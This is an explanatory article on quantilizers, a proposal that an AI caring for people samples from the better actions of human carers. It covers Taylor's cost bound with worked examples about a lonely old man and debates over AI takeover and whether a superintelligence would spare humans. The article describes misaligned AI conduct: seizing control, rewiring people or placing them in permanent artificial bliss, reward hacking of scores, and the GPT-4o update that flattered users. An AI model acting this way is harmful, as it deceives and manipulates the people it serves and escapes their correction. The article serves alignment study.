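# Quantilizing over human caretaking behavior: can sampling from human-like help keep an AI's kindness recognizable?

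## An AI that cares a little about people

Quantilizing over human caretaking behavior is a proposed way for an artificial intelligence to look after people. The AI would pick at random from among the better things that human carers do in the same situation, rather than search for the best possible method of making human lives go well. The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. It is meant to address the worry that an AI far more capable than people might care about them and have ample resources to help them, but do so in ways they would find horrible.

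The worry arose from a debate about whether such an AI would care about people at all. In 2023 two alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, discussed the question in the comments under an essay by Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about superhuman AI. Soares argued in the essay that humans inherited their broad concern for other beings, and that an intelligent mind need not acquire it. Christiano mostly didn't dispute this, but he objected to a narrower idea he saw as implicit in the essay, that an AI that had seized control would care so little about humans that it would use them for their atoms.

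### The price of a small kindness

Christiano used "kindness" narrowly to mean caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist, and caring that they get what they actually want. In his example, someone who only liked the look of cows might be happier with an improved cow-shaped object, whereas a kind person wants the actual cows to have what they want. He measured kindness by the share of its resources that an agent would spend this way, and he put humans above one millionth. As Christiano read them, Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky were about 90 percent confident that an AI's share would be below one trillionth. Christiano wanted to know what justified this millionfold drop.

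Christiano's own case starts from humans, the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, who turned out to be kind at the level in dispute. Human preferences are also a mess of loosely related pieces, and the more pieces a mind has, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind. Selection would hardly act against kindness that takes up so few resources. AI training even favors kindness in some ways, because developers train AI systems to imitate people, many of them kind, and reward the systems for appearing kind. Christiano did accept one counterargument. Evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly dumb, but developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, and enough training on cases where kindness is a real handicap would eventually remove it. He also thought an AI takeover would have roughly even odds of killing billions of people.

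Both camps agree that sparing humanity would take only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) noted that Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky as seen from the Sun, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then $170 billion, is about $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who would like it, though he could. For Yudkowsky, Earth's survival therefore depends almost entirely on whether the AI wants to spare it. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the safety research group Redwood Research, estimated that keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use up well below a billionth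 of the resources it would eventually reach. Keeping them only as digital copies of their brains might take closer to a trillionth. Exactly how much the AI cares therefore matters. Christiano thought that an AI with a billionth part of kindness would not need to let anyone die, but that at a trillionth it became a serious question whether people would survive only as stored brain states.

Redwood Research guessed that an AI that had taken over would be at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive in perhaps 85 percent of cases, counting motives that come from trade with other powerful beings as well as from the AI's own preferences. This guess is only about survival, and an AI that wants people alive can still have strange views about what to do with them.

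### Kind by whose standard

Soares conceded that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way, there was a decent chance that people alive today would enjoy their future. But he objected that too much depends on what "the right way" means. He renamed Christiano's quantity "pseudokindness", because ordinary kindness has too many other associations, and argued that the definition leaves almost everything unspecified.

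An AI might satisfy people's preferences by granting wishes, but then only the most careful and conscientious people would still be alive and well. If it tried to give a baby what the baby wants, it would have to decide whether the baby should ever grow up. It could go by what people say they want, what their choices reveal, or what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which alignment researchers call coherent extrapolated volition. Soares thought the last of these was the one that mattered, and that it was a small target among the alternatives. He described an undramatic failure in which people, whose preferences are not very consistent, could endorse every step of a long chain and arrive somewhere they would have refused at the start. Similarly, a teenager with a bad philosophy might commit to it permanently if given the power.

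He also doubted that humans pass the test. He guessed that people who met a young alien species would sooner teach the aliens the meaning of friendship than fulfil the desires the aliens already had. Christiano replied that most people would try something else if they found that someone disliked their help. Whether a helper would consult the people it helps became a separate dispute.

The underlying question is whose standard decides whether help has succeeded. An AI can be kind on humans' own terms, helping people in the way they themselves understand and want. It can also be kind by its own idea of human good, which it may have formed from human data and may hold steadily, but which no human ever agreed to. While the AI has little power, the two are hard to tell apart because its options are mostly ordinary ones. They diverge when it has great power, and two bad outcomes recur in the discussion.

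One is permanent artificial bliss. Suppose the AI takes feeling happy to be all that is good for people. Friendship and work are then indirect ways of producing that feeling, and stimulating the brain directly produces more of it, without interruption and with fewer resources. People stay alive and content, but nothing ever happens to them.

In the other ending, the AI replaces people with versions that are easier to please. Here the AI cares that people get what they want, which sounds kind. But actual people have wants that are hard to satisfy and often conflict, and an AI able to alter people or make new ones can choose whose wants it has to satisfy. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the small-scale example of a drug that makes people care about nothing except taking the drug. An AI whose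 goal was to satisfy human preferences could have a motive to hand it out. This ending is the more troubling of the two because correcting the AI's theory of happiness would not prevent it.

Neither ending would necessarily count as extinction in the everyday sense. Redwood Research still counts such cases as death if the AI changes people into something extremely different without their informed consent, such as by rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI. It considers such outcomes unlikely.

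### From killing to warping

Soares wrote that the exchange was pushing him "somewhat" toward the view that a random unfriendly AI would keep existing humans around and warp them in some direction it preferred, rather than kill them as he had previously expected. He reasoned that preferences about existing agents might just be a common way for an AI's drives to turn out. He thought the argument plausibly raised the probability of this to at least one in a thousand, but said he did not know where he would end up. Even if the probability is small, the possibility that an AI will care slightly about people makes it important how it cares.

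*Resources for Chapter 5*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rests much of its case on two claims: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. A companion page, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, adds that partial success does not scale the way people imagine. An AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is not necessarily 95 percent nice, and a superintelligence with every human value except a taste for novelty might repeat the same best day forever.

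Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI with a drive resembling conservation might preserve humanity but edit it to suit the AI's other preferences. Human conservationists, given the means, would probably edit nature in the same way, removing the mosquitoes that kill children or at least supplying anesthetic to animals that larvae eat alive. Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI does spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might satisfy spite and vengeance as faithfully as love, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions,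 and they expect that no AI will start down this path.

The list shows that the phrase is ambiguous, but it is weaker evidence about how likely each interpretation is. Almost any request has many perverse interpretations, and we can infer little from their number about which interpretation a system trained on human writing would acquire. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that someone could in principle build an AI that does what people mean, though they regard it as a pipe dream with present methods and under the pressure of a race.

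The disagreement continues. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported in October that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. A month later Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. An important disagreement between them was over how well future AIs would treat people, and how much we can infer about that from today's AIs, which mostly seem pretty nice.

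### Where a good measure stops being good

Soares's objection concerns what the AI cares about. The harm also depends on how hard the AI optimizes, as the example of a babysitter shows.

Some parents want their child to have a good evening while they are out. They cannot observe that directly, so they ask how many of the 180 minutes the child spent calm. That number is a *score*: a figure attached to each option that lets someone rank the options. Imagine that a hundred evenings with ordinary sitters go like this:

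| What the sitter does | Evenings out of 100 | Calm minutes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reads stories and plays | 60 | 160 |
| Puts on a film | 30 | 140 |
| Ignores the child | 9 | 90 |
| Gives the child a sedating cough syrup | 1 | 180 |

The middle column is a *probability distribution*, a list of possible outcomes and how likely each one is. The *expected value* of the score is its average, with each outcome weighted by its likelihood. Here it is (60 × 160 + 30 × 140 + 9 × 90 + 1 × 180) / 100, or just under 148 calm minutes.

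In the first three rows, the score reflects how good the child's evening is, since a calmer child is having a better one. In the last row, which has the highest score, it does not reflect this at all. Parents who take whichever sitter comes along get the syrup one evening in a hundred, while those who insist on the highest score get it every time.

Alignment researchers call this failure *extremal Goodhart*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The measure tracks its target in ordinary cases but stops tracking it at extreme values. Demski and Garrabrant stress that this gives little warning, because someone who selects only gently may see nothing wrong with the measure before stronger selection reaches cases that behave quite differently. They suggest that manipulation of people may be an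 example, because typical actions leave human wants alone, while actions that score extremely well on satisfying those wants tend to tamper with them. They leave open whether this is extremal Goodhart or some related failure. Either way, the bliss machine and the easily pleased replacements, like the cough syrup in the table, rank at the top and are far from anything a decent carer would normally do.

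Oliver Habryka, who joined the exchange between Christiano and Soares, made a similar prediction about kindness itself. He expected that once a mind reflected on the concept at length and pursued it with great power, it would no longer match what people mean by kindness. Another participant answered that a nice person is not trying to be maximally nice. If that is right, an AI could hold a fairly ordinary idea of human welfare and avoid the worst outcomes by not trying to maximize it.

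Under the proposal, an AI that cares about human welfare would exercise that restraint by taking the range of things human carers do in a given situation, ranking them by an imperfect score for welfare, and picking at random from the top fraction. An AI that chooses this way is called a *quantilizer*. Nearly everything it did would be something a human carer might plausibly have done, so people should be able to recognize its help as kindness, and the ranking would make that help somewhat better than average. The idea combines the mathematical work on agents that limit how hard they optimize with the argument over whether an AI would be kind, two literatures that have mostly been separate.

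## How a quantilizer chooses, and the bound on harm

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in 2015. She wanted an alternative to the usual model of an ideal agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected score, because such an agent ignores whatever its score leaves out. In her example, an agent whose only task is to make money on the stock market ignores whether it causes a crash. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, suggests that the agent could instead choose among actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them.

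### The rule and its two extremes

A *q-quantilizer* uses the *welfare score*, a fraction q greater than 0 and at most 1, and a *base distribution*, which here is the probability that a human carer would take each possible action. It ranks the actions from highest score to lowest and keeps the top actions that together make up a share q of the base probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

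Write B(a) for the base probability of an action a, and P(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The remaining actions have a total base probability of q, and their new probabilities must add up to 1, so the quantilizer divides by q:

- P(a) = B(a)/q if the action lies wholly within the top share q.
- P(a) = 0 if it lies wholly below.
- If the action straddles the line, P(a) is whatever probability is left over, which is never more than B(a)/q.

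When several actions have the same score, the agent can order them however it likes.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes the method as a way of interpolating between copying people and optimizing a score. With q = 1, the quantilizer keeps every action and chooses each with the same probability a human carer would, which is *imitation*. As q approaches 0, it settles on the highest-scoring action that has any base probability. Unlike an ordinary maximizer, a quantilizer can never choose an action that no carer would take, but when q is small it may well choose one that hardly any carer would.

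### The lonely old man

In an invented case, an old man lives alone and is lonely, and an AI with some concern for his welfare has to decide what to do for him. It knows how often human carers take each action in such cases, and it has a welfare score from 0 to 10 for how content he is likely to seem afterwards. The last column of the table gives each action's *hidden harm*, which the score leaves out, on the same scale. The AI does not know these figures.

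| Action | Base probability | Welfare score | Hidden cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Make a routine visit | 0.40 | 2 | 0 |
| Sit and talk with him | 0.30 | 5 | 0 |
| Arrange visits from his family | 0.19 | 7 | 0 |
| Reunite him with an old friend | 0.08 | 8 | 0 |
| Sedate him | 0.02 | 9 | 50 |
| Take over his affairs | 0.0099 | 3 | 20 |
| Put him into permanent artificial bliss | 0.0001 | 10 | 10,000 |

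Suppose q = 0.1. Bliss has the highest score and takes up 0.0001 of the available 0.1. Sedation comes next and takes up 0.02. The reunion has a base probability of 0.08, but only 0.0799 is left, so only that much of it counts. Dividing each amount by 0.1 gives the final probabilities. The AI reunites the man with his friend 79.9 percent of the time, sedates him 20 percent of the time, and puts him into permanent bliss 0.1 percent of the time. If q is 0.01 instead, bliss and sedation use up the whole 0.01. The AI then sedates him 99 percent of the time, chooses bliss the other 1 percent, and never arranges the reunion.

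| q | Average score | Average hidden cost | Score minus cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (imitation) | 4.48 | 2.20 | 2.28 |
| 0.5 | 6.40 | 4.00 | 2.40 |
| 0.1 | 8.20 | 20.00 | −11.80 |
| 0.01 | 9.01 | 149.50 | −140.49 |

The average score rises steadily down this table, while the man's actual welfare rises slightly and then collapses. Demski and Garrabrant warned of this when they described q as a knob that seems to improve performance, while increasing risk, until a failure that may be sudden. The best setting here is about q = 0.59, which keeps every action that scores 5 or more and has a value of about 2.80. Anything below about 0.48 is worse for the man than imitation. An AI without information about the hidden harms can't calculate either number. At q = 0.1, sedation and bliss each account for half of the hidden harm, but sedation happens one time in five and bliss one time in a thousand.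 A supervisor who checked a few hundred cases would see the sedation but probably miss the bliss.

Language models show the same rise and fall. Developers sometimes have a model write several answers and keep the one that scores highest on a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of such methods, true quality must first improve and then decline as selection gets stronger. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the decline to reward models that are accurate only on typical answers, since the highest-scoring answer in a very large batch is usually not typical.

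### The cost bound

The quantilizer at q = 0.1 did badly, but there was a limit to how badly it could do. No action is more than 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer as under the base distribution. Carey states this as a lemma, and it follows from the rule, which sets P(a) to B(a)/q, a smaller value, or zero.

Now let C(a) be the hidden cost of an action, and suppose it is never negative. Multiply both sides of P(a) ≤ B(a)/q by C(a), and add up over all the actions:

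sum of P(a) × C(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of B(a) × C(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, or *base cost*. So a q-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the base cost, which is the *cost bound*. In MIRI's description of Taylor's result, a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The proof does not depend on which actions are harmful or why. Someone who doesn't know what is wrong with the welfare score can therefore still use the bound, provided they trust that human carers do little hidden harm on average.

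In the carer example, the base cost is 0.02 × 50 + 0.0099 × 20 + 0.0001 × 10,000 = 2.198. At q = 0.1 the bound is therefore 21.98, and the quantilizer's actual cost is 20. The bound is slightly higher because the base cost includes the harm done by carers who take over the man's affairs, an action that scores too low for the quantilizer to choose. If all the hidden cost had been in the top tenth of the ranking, the actual cost would have equaled the bound.

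Demski and Garrabrant reach the same bound by noting that, in the worst case, all the overestimation is in the options the agent keeps. They also work backwards from an acceptable level of expected harm, dividing the expected harm under the base distribution by that level to get q. Someone willing to accept an average hidden harm of 4.4 for the old man could set q at 0.5.

The bound also applies to the chance of a single catastrophe. Let the cost be 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. The base cost is then the probability ε that a human carer would bring it about, and the quantilizer's probability of doing so is at most ε/q. Permanent bliss has ε = 0.0001, so its probability is at most 0.001 at q = 0.1 and at most 0.01 at q = 0.01. Among a million such old men, human carers would put about 100 into permanent bliss, while the AI at q = 0.1 would do it to about 1,000. The catastrophe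 stays rare as long as ε is much smaller than q, but only ε = 0 rules it out. Once q is as small as ε, the bound is 1 and no longer limits the probability, so at q = 0.0001 this AI can choose permanent bliss every time, and it does.

Taylor used the same idea to answer an objection to *satisficing*, the older idea of an agent that accepts any action above some threshold. A satisficer might build a maximizer, since that is a very effective way to meet a threshold. But MIRI points out that maximizing isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If human carers almost never hand their decisions to a maximizer or seize control of resources, a quantilizer will seldom do so either, and how seldom again depends on ε/q.

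### Why the choice is random

Random choice looks wasteful in the carer example only if the AI knows that the reunion is harmless. An AI with that knowledge could always arrange the reunion and score 8 with no hidden harm, which is far better than any quantilizer does.

Taylor's second main result concerns an agent without such knowledge. Of all the ways of choosing that keep the expected hidden cost within 1/q times the base cost, whatever the hidden costs turn out to be, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected score.

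To see why, suppose that some other method takes an action a with probability greater than B(a)/q. If the hidden cost were all in that action, the method's expected cost would exceed the limit. So a method that stays within the limit for every possible cost must give each action a probability of at most B(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest average score possible under those caps, because it gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out.

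An AI that always arranges the reunion does so 12.5 times as often as human carers do. Suppose the base harm stayed at 2.198 but all of it came from reunions, perhaps because old friends sometimes ask to borrow money. Each reunion would then cause about 27.5 in hidden harm, and this AI would cause the full amount. The quantilizer at q = 0.1 would cause about 22, which is within its bound.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* called this optimality theorem the important part of Taylor's work. The commenter noted that keeping an AI close to some trusted behavior was not a new idea, and that standard training for language models already includes a penalty for straying. According to the theorem, someone who knows that their base policy is safe, and knows nothing else about the costs except that they are never negative, might as well quantilize.

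Carey shows that some other ways of combining imitation with a score lack this protection. Suppose an agent gets extra reward for resembling people and then takes the single action with the highest total. When actions vary continuously, as doses and timings do, any given action has a base probability of zero. The ratio of the chosen action's probability under the agent to its probability under the base distribution is then infinite, so the possible loss has no limit.

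Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, explain that randomness helps because errors tend to coincide with the options the agent prefers. It wouldn't help if harmful actions were scattered evenly through the ranking. They studied agents that observe false rewards in some situations. In their simplest setting, the agent can remain in any situation it likes. If at most 0.1 percent of situations give false rewards, a quantilizer in this setting loses no more than about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a maximizer could lose nearly everything.

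Everitt and colleagues also found that the kind of randomness matters. In one of their examples, one action leads to a good situation and many lead to a bad one with a falsely high reward. An agent that mostly follows the rewards and sometimes acts at random spends nearly all its time in the bad situation, because most of its random choices lead there. Their quantilizer picks at random between the two situations instead of among the actions, so it ends up in the bad one only half the time.

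A commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* raised a similar worry that a superintelligence might generate thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action, so that a random choice would probably land on one of them. A base distribution drawn from human behavior prevents this. If carers sedate the man 2 percent of the time, a thousand combinations of drug and dose still have a total probability of only 2 percent.

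The worst actions in the table are at the very top of the ranking, so another option is to cut that part off. If the AI discards the top 1 percent and samples from the next 9, it never chooses bliss and sedates the man only 11 percent of the time. The value rises from −11.8 to about 2.5, slightly better than imitation. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, another LessWrong discussion, considers this change. One participant thought it reasonable when most of the danger is in freak cases at the 99.99th percentile and the task needs only a 99th-percentile action. Another explained that the standard quantilizer stays as close to the base distribution as it can, measured by the largest probability ratio, which is what matters for the worst case. Discarding the top 1 percent raises that ratio from 10 to about 11.

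These answers differ because they assume different things about where the harm is. The bound on harm allows for every possible arrangement of hidden harm, including ones where the top of the ranking is perfectly safe. Extremal Goodhart is the claim that errors gather at the top. Anyone who believes that has a reason to exclude the top actions, and Taylor's theorem isn't an argument against doing so, because it assumes no knowledge of where the harm is. Deciding where to cut is harder. When a commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* suggested sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles, another replied that this band would probably contain bad actions too.

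In practice, an AI could approximate a quantilizer by drawing a batch of actions from a model of human carers and picking at random from the best of them. An even simpler method is to draw N actions and take the highest-scoring one. An action can be chosen only if it is drawn, and the chance of drawing it at least once is at most N times its base probability, so the bound on harm holds with N in place of 1/q. In the carer example, the best of ten draws would be sedation about 18 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a quantilizer at q = 0.1.

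### When imitation has the better guarantee

The cost bound limits harm to a multiple of what human carers do, so it can still allow a lot of harm if they do a lot. Whether quantilizing is worthwhile can be judged by its guaranteed value, which is the average score minus the most that the hidden cost could be. At q = 0.5 the average score is 6.40 and the bound on cost is 4.40, so the guaranteed value is about 2.00. Imitation's is 4.48 minus 2.20, or 2.28. An AI that knew the base cost but didn't know which actions it came from would therefore have a better guarantee if it copied human carers. The actual value at q = 0.5 is higher, at 2.40, but only because taking over the man's affairs, which is harmful, happens to score low.

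A milder setting of q = 0.6 does somewhat better. The AI drops the routine visits and keeps everything else, and the guaranteed value is 2.47. But the range of useful settings is narrow, since the guarantee is higher than imitation's only when q is above about 0.55.

The smaller q is, the smaller the base cost must be for quantilizing to have a better guarantee than imitation. With the same scores, the base cost would have to be below about 1.92 for q = 0.5 and below about 0.41 for q = 0.1. Suppose no carer would ever sedate the man or put him into permanent bliss, and they made routine visits instead. Only the takeover of his affairs would then do any hidden harm, and the base cost would fall to about 0.20. At q = 0.1, the AI would arrange the reunion 80 percent of the time and family visits the other 20 percent. Its average score would be 7.8, with no actual hidden cost, and its guaranteed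 value would be 5.8, compared with about 4.1 for imitation. So whether quantilizing helps here depends on about 2 percent of what human carers do.

It is hard to be confident about such rare actions. If the hidden cost of permanent bliss were 10 million instead of 10,000, the base cost would rise from about 2.2 to just over 1,000, even though the carers behaved exactly as before. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post about building quantilizers out of language models, said that the guarantee disappears if hidden costs have no upper limit, though the proof needs only a finite average. Estimating that average means multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous cost, and few people could claim to know either number well.

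The post is fairly pessimistic. It argues that a quantilizer is more powerful than the model it samples from only to the extent that it does things that are unlikely under that model, and that this also makes it more dangerous. A commenter replied that this misses the purpose of quantilizers, which is to be safer than systems that optimize freely, in cases where the underlying behavior is safe and a little selection is enough. Both points seem right. In the carer example, for example, q = 0.1 is much worse than imitation but vastly better than choosing bliss every time. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions Taylor's method under "limited optimization" but says it probably isn't worthwhile, because it would restrict all of an AI's planning.

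### When the score misses benefits as well as harms

So far, we have assumed that hidden costs are never negative, which means an action can be worse than its score but never better. In care, though, an action can often be better than its score. A routine visit scores only 2, but a carer who visits every week may notice that the old man has stopped eating.

Carey worked out what happens without this assumption. In his framework, an action's true value is its score plus a hidden reward, which may be positive or negative. He assumes only that the average hidden reward of the human demonstrations is at least −k, where k corresponds to the base cost, and looks for the strategy with the best worst case. That strategy depends on how large the hidden rewards can be.

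| Hidden rewards | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| At most c, with no limit on harm | A q-quantilizer | Its average score − k/q − (1 − q)c/q |
| At least −c, with no limit on benefit | Maximizing or imitation, whichever has the higher guarantee | Highest score − c, or imitation's average score − k |
| No limit in either direction | Imitation | Its average score − k |

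The guarantee for hidden rewards of at most c comes from subtracting c from every hidden reward, so that none is positive, then applying the cost bound and adding c back. When c is zero, this is Taylor's original result. A positive c lowers the guarantee by (1 − q)c/q, which can matter a great deal. For example, if any action by the gentler carers, who never sedate anyone, might do up to 1 point of unseen good, the guarantee at q = 0.1 drops by 9 points, from 5.8 to about −3.2, while imitation's is still about 4.1. In the worst case, all the actions that the AI has discarded were doing unseen good that made up for harm in the actions it kept.

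If harm has a limit but benefits don't, no quantilizer with q strictly between 0 and 1 has the best guarantee. Suppose the routine visits, which the AI never makes at q = 0.5, have enormous hidden benefits. The human average can then be acceptable even if every action the AI takes is as harmful as the limit allows. The AI would do better to take the highest-scoring action, which would be no more harmful, or to copy people and keep the benefits. If nothing could do the old man more than 5 points of hidden harm, even an AI that always chose the top score of 10 would have a guaranteed value of 5. With a limit of 10,000, imitating people is clearly better.

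When neither harm nor benefit has a limit, any departure from imitation can be arbitrarily bad. An agent that departs from imitation must take some action more often than people do and another less often, and Carey's proof assigns a harm to the first and a matching benefit to the second. Suppose each set of family visits does 100 points of hidden harm, because the relatives quarrel over the will, while each routine visit does 47.5 points of hidden good. Human carers arrange family visits 19 percent of the time and make routine visits 40 percent of the time, so the effects cancel out. An AI with q = 0.5 arranges family visits 38 percent of the time and never makes a routine visit, so it loses 38 points on average. With larger harms and benefits, the loss could grow without limit.

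Counting only harms restores the cost bound, because costs are then never negative, but the bound may be too large to reassure anyone. The base cost now includes all the hidden harm that human carers do, with nothing subtracted for the good. Taylor raised this problem under the name *butterfly effects*. An ordinary action can have large unintended consequences. For example, a phone call that delays someone by three minutes might cause a road accident or prevent one. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 1,000 points of hidden harm in this way and the other half do 1,000 points of hidden good. The net effect averages zero, but the harm alone averages 500 points, so the cost bound at q = 0.1 is 5,000.

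Even when the guarantee is useless, the harm may not happen. If the AI has no idea which phone calls cause accidents, its ranking is unrelated to them, and the good and bad effects cancel out for the AI just as they do for people. The danger comes when the AI can foresee such effects and its score counts only some of them. It might predict that if it phones the man's daughter at exactly 9:07, she will end up moving in with him and her marriage will break up as a result. The move greatly improves the score, which ignores the breakup. Human carers phone daughters at 9:07 too, so the call has an ordinary base probability and looks normal, but they don't choose the minute for its effect on her marriage. By selecting for the foreseen benefit, the AI also selects for the harm that comes with it, and it loses the accidental good that offsets such harm in ordinary life.

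How well the guarantee applies to caretaking therefore depends largely on how powerful the carer is. In an afternoon, an assistant with roughly the means and foresight of a human visitor can do only a limited amount of good that its score misses, so c is fairly small. Mild quantilizing could then be worthwhile if the carers it learned from rarely do harm. An AI with lasting control over people's lives affects whom they meet, what they come to want and which children are born, and it can foresee much more of this than any human carer. The harm and the good that its score misses have no useful limit, so this AI belongs in the last row of the table, where only imitation has a guarantee. Even that guarantee is only that the AI will do as well as human carers do on average.

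All of these results are about the worst case, and there may be no adversary arranging the hidden rewards. In Carey's experiments, quantilizers did better than maximizers in all three test environments, although the theory gave them a guarantee in only one. A quantilizer without a guarantee may still do well, but justifying its use would require evidence about how the welfare score actually goes wrong. The bound on harm was attractive because it didn't require that evidence.

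Taylor suggested a partial remedy, which she called targeted impact. MIRI describes it as requiring the quantilizer to have low impact only in a specified domain, and says this might bring more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional increase in cost. For the old man, the designers might require human carers to have a low base cost only for his health, money and freedom, and accept that nobody can say much about road accidents. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says it is unclear where the improvement comes from, because the resulting procedure looks the same as ordinary quantilizing. In the carer example it would be the same, with the same ranking and random choice. The restriction makes the base cost easier to estimate, but the bound then covers only the harms on the designers' list.

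## The welfare score and what selection does to it

The cost bound holds for any welfare score, even a useless one, but quantilizing can improve on imitation only if the score is related to welfare. With an unrelated score, a quantilizer would pick at random from an arbitrary tenth of what human carers do, and people would on average be no better off than under imitation.

Because the AI picks only from what carers do, most of its failures will be ordinary human failures. Hardly any carer puts people into permanent bliss, but many flatter, hold back bad news, or do everything for a person until he can no longer do it himself. Suppose 5 percent of what carers say to an old man about his plans is flattery, and he likes flattery best. If the score measures how much he likes the reply, an AI with q = 0.1 will flatter him half the time.

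### Three candidate scores

The AI could rank actions by the mood the man reports the same day, by whether he approves of the help when asked months later, or by how well a model trained on many people's lives predicts he will be doing. These measures would be wrong in different ways.

| Score | What it ranks too high | What it ranks too low |
|---|---|---|
| Reported mood | Sedatives, flattery, comforting lies | Physiotherapy, a hard talk about whether he should still drive |
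| Later approval | Help that changes his tastes or makes him dependent, harm he never finds out about | Help he never notices or always resents |
| Predicted well-being | Unusual actions that resemble good ones in the training data | Things that matter to him but to few other people |

The carer example scores actions by how content the man seems afterwards, which is close to reported mood, and sedation came second. Scoring by his later approval would probably move sedation down, since people tend to be angry when they learn that a carer has drugged them. But permanent bliss would still come first, because a man in permanent bliss approves of everything.

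Approval is unreliable whenever the help changes the person asked to approve. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) simulated a simple system that recommends 100 items in sequence to a user whose taste is partly fixed and partly an average of what the user has already consumed. They generated 100,000 versions of the system and scored each with a model of the user that underestimated how fast the user's taste shifts. The score's correlation with the user's true satisfaction was 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the version with the highest score reached a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best version reached 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive rather than compelling.

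Predicted well-being doesn't depend on what this man says, so the AI can't raise it by flattering him. But the model has to learn from something measurable, such as questionnaires, health records or carers' ratings, and it inherits their faults. Of the three scores, predicted well-being also comes closest to letting the AI decide what is good for him. Later approval seems the best of the three for kindness on humans' own terms, because the man himself is the judge. The AI would still need a separate way to exclude actions that work by changing his judgment, since their scores look just like those of real help.

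### A chatbot that users liked too much

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Its training had used something like approval as a score, in the form of a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

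OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, though none of them specifically measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the update before launch liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version.

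The user trial was a poor check on the new training signal because both measured whether people liked the replies. A test needs to fail in different ways from the score it checks, and the expert testers' unease was the only evidence here that met this condition.

OpenAI trained this model by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated replies more likely but, unlike a quantilizer, sets no fixed limit on how much more likely. A quantilizer would have changed the model's replies less, but a base distribution of human replies would not have kept flattery out, because people often flatter each other.

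OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which amounts to a move from reported mood toward later approval. This should help with flattery that people later regret, but less when they come to depend on it.

### Armstrong's two pictures

Whether any value of q works depends on which actions rank near the top. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrated this with two pictures that plot each action by its score and its hidden harm.

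In the hopeful picture, most actions score modestly, a smaller group scores better, and both do little harm. A tiny group scores best and does enormous harm. A quantilizer works if its top fraction consists mainly of the better-scoring, harmless group. If q is too large, the AI mostly does mediocre things, and if q is too small, everything it does is harmful. The carer example fits this picture, with family visits and the reunion scoring just below sedation and bliss.

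In the other picture, every high-scoring action is harmful. Suppose a care home scores its carers by how seldom residents complain, and even well-treated residents complain about the food once or twice a week. The only residents who never complain are then those whom carers have sedated, frightened or isolated. Any selection for a high score selects for mistreatment, so the best setting is q = 1. Armstrong concludes that in such cases the designers have chosen a terrible score. The AI can't tell which picture applies, because it sees the scores but not the hidden costs.

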